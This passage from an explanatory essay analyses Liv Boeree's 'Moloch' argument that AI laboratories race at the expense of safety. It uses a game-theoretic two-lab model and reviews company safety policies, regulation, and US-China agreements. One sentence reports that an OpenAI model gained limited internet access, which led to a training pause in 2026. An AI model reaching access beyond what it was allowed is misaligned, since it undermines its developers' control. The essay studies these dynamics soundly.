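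In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) nevertheless sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The national race may have become more real since people began warning about it. But Boeree's argument depends only on the race between companies, which Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts.

His objection matters more for whether those companies are trapped. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds them all, yet Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI. A company could reasonably oppose a rule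 that left foreign rivals free to race, but this reason is weak if those rivals aren't racing.

### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI's own policy includes part of the mechanism Boeree describes. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which covers dangerous capabilities, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

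Such a clause makes sense even for a company that is not trying to win, because withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm if it is already available elsewhere. But a rival's carelessness could lower OpenAI's standards, and if other companies adopted the same rule, one careless release could lower everyone's. The clause is a plan for what to do under pressure, so it cannot show that safety has already eroded.

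OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. That is a long delay in a race, so it is evidence against Boeree's account. In the two-laboratory example, a company would accept such a delay if it believed the danger was high. Fear of a public scandal could also have led OpenAI to wait.

OpenAI's promises are weaker evidence. Topol mentioned the company's commitment to put 20 percent of its resources into alignment, but said that such commitments had not yet led to action.

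The delay to GPT-4 may also have done fairly little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. ChatGPT was already the best-known chatbot when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no rival had released a clearly better model during the delay. On Boeree's argument, laboratories will compromise on safety when it threatens their position, so a stronger counterexample would be a laboratory that held back a model for a year while its rivals overtook it.

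## Boeree's remedies and whether they would work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once came fairly close to holding back a model while its rivals overtook it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company arguably could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but waited because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. He said the delay had real commercial consequences. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway.

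Boeree is looking for ways to make this kind of restraint work. Four chapters of the March 2023 Future of Life Institute episode, about eighteen minutes in all, cover remedies: resisting Moloch, new institutions, win-win, and changing systems. In her Clearer Thinking interview, she described two ways out of a Moloch trap. One is to redesign the game so that its incentives no longer produce the bad outcome. The other is to get the players to see where their actions lead, so that they accept a small personal loss for everyone's sake. For something as large as the media industry, she thought both were "equally impossible, frankly", and she admitted that she had no solution yet.

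### Resisting Moloch

Boeree considers refusal by ordinary people one of the most promising approaches. Her examples are the end of slavery and the growth of concern for animals, where she thinks many people changed their minds without waiting for a law. Greenberg objected that American slaveholders had no choice about abolition, and she agreed that it was top-down in the United States. She also values gossip, because it warns communities about members who exploit them.

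Moral change can spread gradually when each person who changes does some good alone. A man who gives up dogfighting spares his own dogs, whatever his neighbours do. A laboratory that reforms alone in a race achieves less. In the two-laboratory example, when *d* (the chance that a careless winner causes a disaster) is 0.2 and both laboratories cut safety, the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If one of them becomes careful, the risk falls only to 16 percent, because the careless one now wins 80 percent of the time.

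The careful laboratory also gives up half its expected winnings, which fall from 40 to 20, while its rival's rise from 40 to 64. Outsiders, who would lose 1,000 in a disaster, are better off by 40 on average, so the sacrifice does more good than harm. But the laboratory's investors would have to accept their loss while a competitor gained.

A joint promise avoids this problem if everyone keeps it. In 2017, AI researchers and executives signed the Asilomar AI Principles, one of which asks teams to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention that features Boeree. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the programme it was depressing to see how some of the principles had aged. The signatories faced no penalty for breaking their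 promise and had no reliable way to check whether others were keeping it.

### New institutions

On Hear This Idea, Boeree called regulation the best mechanism so far for limiting the harm companies do to others. Her examples were casinos, which have to make at least some effort to check for addiction, and polluters, which pay penalties if they don't switch to cleaner fuels. She thinks AI needs some regulation too.

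When *d* is 0.2, a laboratory with a careful rival gains 14 by cutting safety (64 instead of 50), and one with a careless rival gains 20 (40 instead of 20). A penalty above 20 therefore makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty between 14 and 20 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each laboratory does best by matching its rival. If inspectors catch only one careless laboratory in four, the threshold of 20 rises to 80, which is most of the prize.

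Hear This Idea's host suggested clarifying whom people can sue when an AI system harms them, just as a customer with food poisoning can sue a restaurant. Suppose a laboratory pays only after causing a disaster. When both laboratories cut safety, each has a 10 percent chance of causing one, so the damages have to exceed 200 to outweigh the gain of 20. That is twice the value of the prize, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Punishing carelessness before anything goes wrong is more effective, but it requires inspectors who can recognise carelessness.

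Boeree's favourite examples of escape from a Moloch trap are international. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Twelve countries agreed in 1959 to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes, and the treaty has held. By her figures, the world's stock of nuclear weapons has fallen from about 60,000 to 12,000 or 13,000.

These cases show that governments can escape a trap, but each had an advantage that AI may lack. Manufacturers found good substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and countries that joined the protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not. Antarctica is so cold and remote that countries had little to gain by breaking the treaty. A country with ten thousand nuclear warheads can scrap one and still destroy its enemy, but a laboratory that stops just short of building the most powerful AI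 may lose everything it was competing for, at least if the winner's lead lasts.

Treaties also need renewing. Boeree told Clearer Thinking in 2023 that nuclear cooperation was starting to weaken, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

### Win-win and artificial wisdom

Boeree invented a character called Win-Win to represent healthy competition. Like Moloch, Win-Win loves competing, but it knows when to cooperate instead of having to win every game it plays. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that she didn't know enough to devise a mathematically rigorous remedy, so she was offering a mindset, which she called her "hand-wavy solution".

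In Boeree's second Future of Life Institute interview, Docker asked whether there were problems that no intelligence could solve, and gave North Korea's entrenched regime as an example. Boeree's intuition was that everything could become a win-win, but she admitted that her "logical brain does not have a coherent answer as to why".

A prisoner's dilemma always contains an outcome that both players prefer to the trap, so the two laboratories already have a win-win available. The difficulty is reaching it and sticking to it. In other conflicts, a win-win is harder to find. If influencers enjoy their beauty filters and only their followers suffer, banning the filters makes the influencers worse off. Everyone could gain only if the followers somehow paid the influencers to stop.

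The right attitude could still help. Suppose *d* is 0.2 and each laboratory gives some weight to outsiders' expected losses. If its rival is careful, cutting safety earns a laboratory 14 more but adds 160 to those losses, so it will hold back if it cares about outsiders at least 9 percent as much as about itself. If its rival is careless, cutting safety earns it 20 more and adds only 40 to those losses, so that figure must exceed 50 percent. Modest concern for outsiders can therefore keep two laboratories careful once both are, but a laboratory needs much more concern to stay careful when its rival is not.

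Boeree also told Docker that people need to build "artificial general wisdom", not only artificial general intelligence. In the definition she used, intelligence is knowing how to win a game, and wisdom is knowing which games to play. She expects that a very wise AI would not see humans as a threat and would get its energy somewhere else. She praised the Rebuilding Meaning project, which planned to collect anonymous stories about meaningful experiences and train a language model on them.

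A model trained on millions of such stories would probably learn a lot about what people value, but that knowledge would not make it care about people, just as it doesn't make a con artist care about his victims. Artificial wisdom wouldn't end the race either, because a laboratory that took extra time to make its AI wise could lose to one that didn't. Boeree's definition is more useful for people deciding whether to start or fund an AI company, since they can still choose not to enter the race.

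### Changing systems

Boeree admires capitalism but told Clearer Thinking that its fatal flaw is that it tends to reduce everything to a single measure, such as profit. She wants companies to count the damage they do to the environment and to people's minds. Greenberg suggested that social media platforms occasionally ask users how good they felt about the last few minutes. Boeree first thought that platforms that did this would lose to those that didn't, though she hoped users would start rewarding the ones that asked.

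She was more excited about technology that lets people cooperate without trusting each other. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use related techniques in nuclear disarmament, so that a country could prove an object is a real warhead without revealing its design. Similar techniques might let an AI lab prove that it has run a safety test without exposing its model to a rival.

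However, such a proof covers only the computation it describes. It can't show that the test was well designed, or that the laboratory isn't training another model at an uninspected site.

Verification without a penalty does nothing when the danger, *d*, is 0.2, but it can be enough when *d* is 0.5, even if it is imperfect. In the second case, if *q* is the chance that the rival is careful, a laboratory can expect 20 + 30*q* from being careful and 25 + 15*q* from cutting safety, so being careful is better whenever *q* is above one-third.

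Greenberg's other example was Kickstarter, where backers pay only if enough others pledge. Two laboratories could make a similar agreement that takes effect only if both sign it. When *d* is 0.2, a laboratory that signs gets 50 if its rival signs too and still gets 40 if the rival refuses, so signing can't leave it worse off. But once both have signed, each would gain 14 by cheating, so the agreement needs inspections and a penalty.

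### A race to the top

In her 2023 TED talk *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, Boeree asked for AI leaders who would refuse to play Moloch's game and would turn the contest into a race to the top. Companies could compete over security standards or dedication to alignment research. She cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a step in this direction. She also said that the real enemy was Moloch, not individual chief executives. This was a gentler view than she had taken in March, when she accused the executives of choosing to trap themselves.

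A race to the top can happen only if safety helps a company win, or at least doesn't put it at much of a disadvantage. In the two-laboratory example, a careless laboratory's 80 percent chance of beating a careful one would fall if customers and recruits preferred careful laboratories, or if safety work became quicker. If it fell below 60 percent, each laboratory would do better to be careful whatever its rival did, even with *d* at 0.2. But customers can't easily see whether a laboratory has skipped a test, so they can reward safety only if someone independent checks it.

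The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned Boeree that leaders who refused to race might get fired, but praised the rest of her talk. They suspected that what leaders are able to do matters more than what they are willing to do. On this view, people should make it possible for companies to compete on safety instead of telling them that they should.

The example supports the commenter. If a board replaces a careful leader with a careless one, the risk rises from 16 percent back to 20, and the leader has lost the job without reducing the risk.

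In later interviews, Boeree largely accepts this. Two months after the talk came out, she told Topol that both the leaders' mindset and the dilemma itself needed tackling. In November 2025 she told The Last Invention that some AI leaders would like to test their products for longer, but could then lose engineers who want to work on the latest and best ones. Short delays are easier to manage. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of them gained limited internet access.

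### Anthropic's policy under pressure

The scaling policy that Boeree praised requires stricter security and safeguards as models become more dangerous. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy and that the others followed within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, but the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

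Anthropic has since weakened parts of the policy. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its third level of security, it decided that this level did not have to protect a model from theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports.

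Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles the dilemma Boeree had described to Topol, and it has some merit, since a lone pause removes only a fifth of the risk when *d* is 0.2. But when *d* is 0.5, a rival may be willing to be careful as long as it trusts Anthropic to be careful too, and a weaker promise gives it less reason for that trust. The risk reports give rivals and the public better information, but they do not reduce the reward for racing.

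### Diplomacy and the agreements of 2026

In November 2025 Boeree told The Last Invention that the race between the United States and China terrified her and that she wanted both countries to exhaust every diplomatic option. If there were no alternative, she would rather the United States won, because its values are closer to hers, but she doubted that anyone could win under present conditions. She took hope from nuclear disarmament, in which each side dismantled some weapons while the other checked. She also wanted people to see Moloch as their common enemy, rather than seeing each other as enemies.

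Boeree called herself a "wisdom accelerator" and was not asking for an end to progress. She said she wanted to build new institutions faster because many existing ones were failing. In her view, people should first decide what future they want to leave their descendants, then build institutions around those values to guide technology. She also still cares about cultural change. For Humanity's *AI Risk, Superintelligence & The Fight Ahead*, another interview from that month, covers the role of women and "mama bear energy" in the AI safety movement.

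The United States took a step towards outside oversight on 29 September 2026, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

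The accord mainly changes what companies can know about each other. When *d* is 0.5, it could work if auditors publish enough for each company to see that its rivals are careful. That would not be enough when *d* is 0.2, because a voluntary accord doesn't impose the penalty of 20 or more that would be needed. The companies also hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client.

The accord doesn't bind Chinese companies. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, but the two governments have since started talking. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke describes a second meeting,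 in Shenzhen in November, after which Trump said, without giving details, that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The incident channel could reduce suspicion by helping each government tell an accident from an attack. But it doesn't let either government check how carefully the other's laboratories work, and it carries no penalty for cutting safety.
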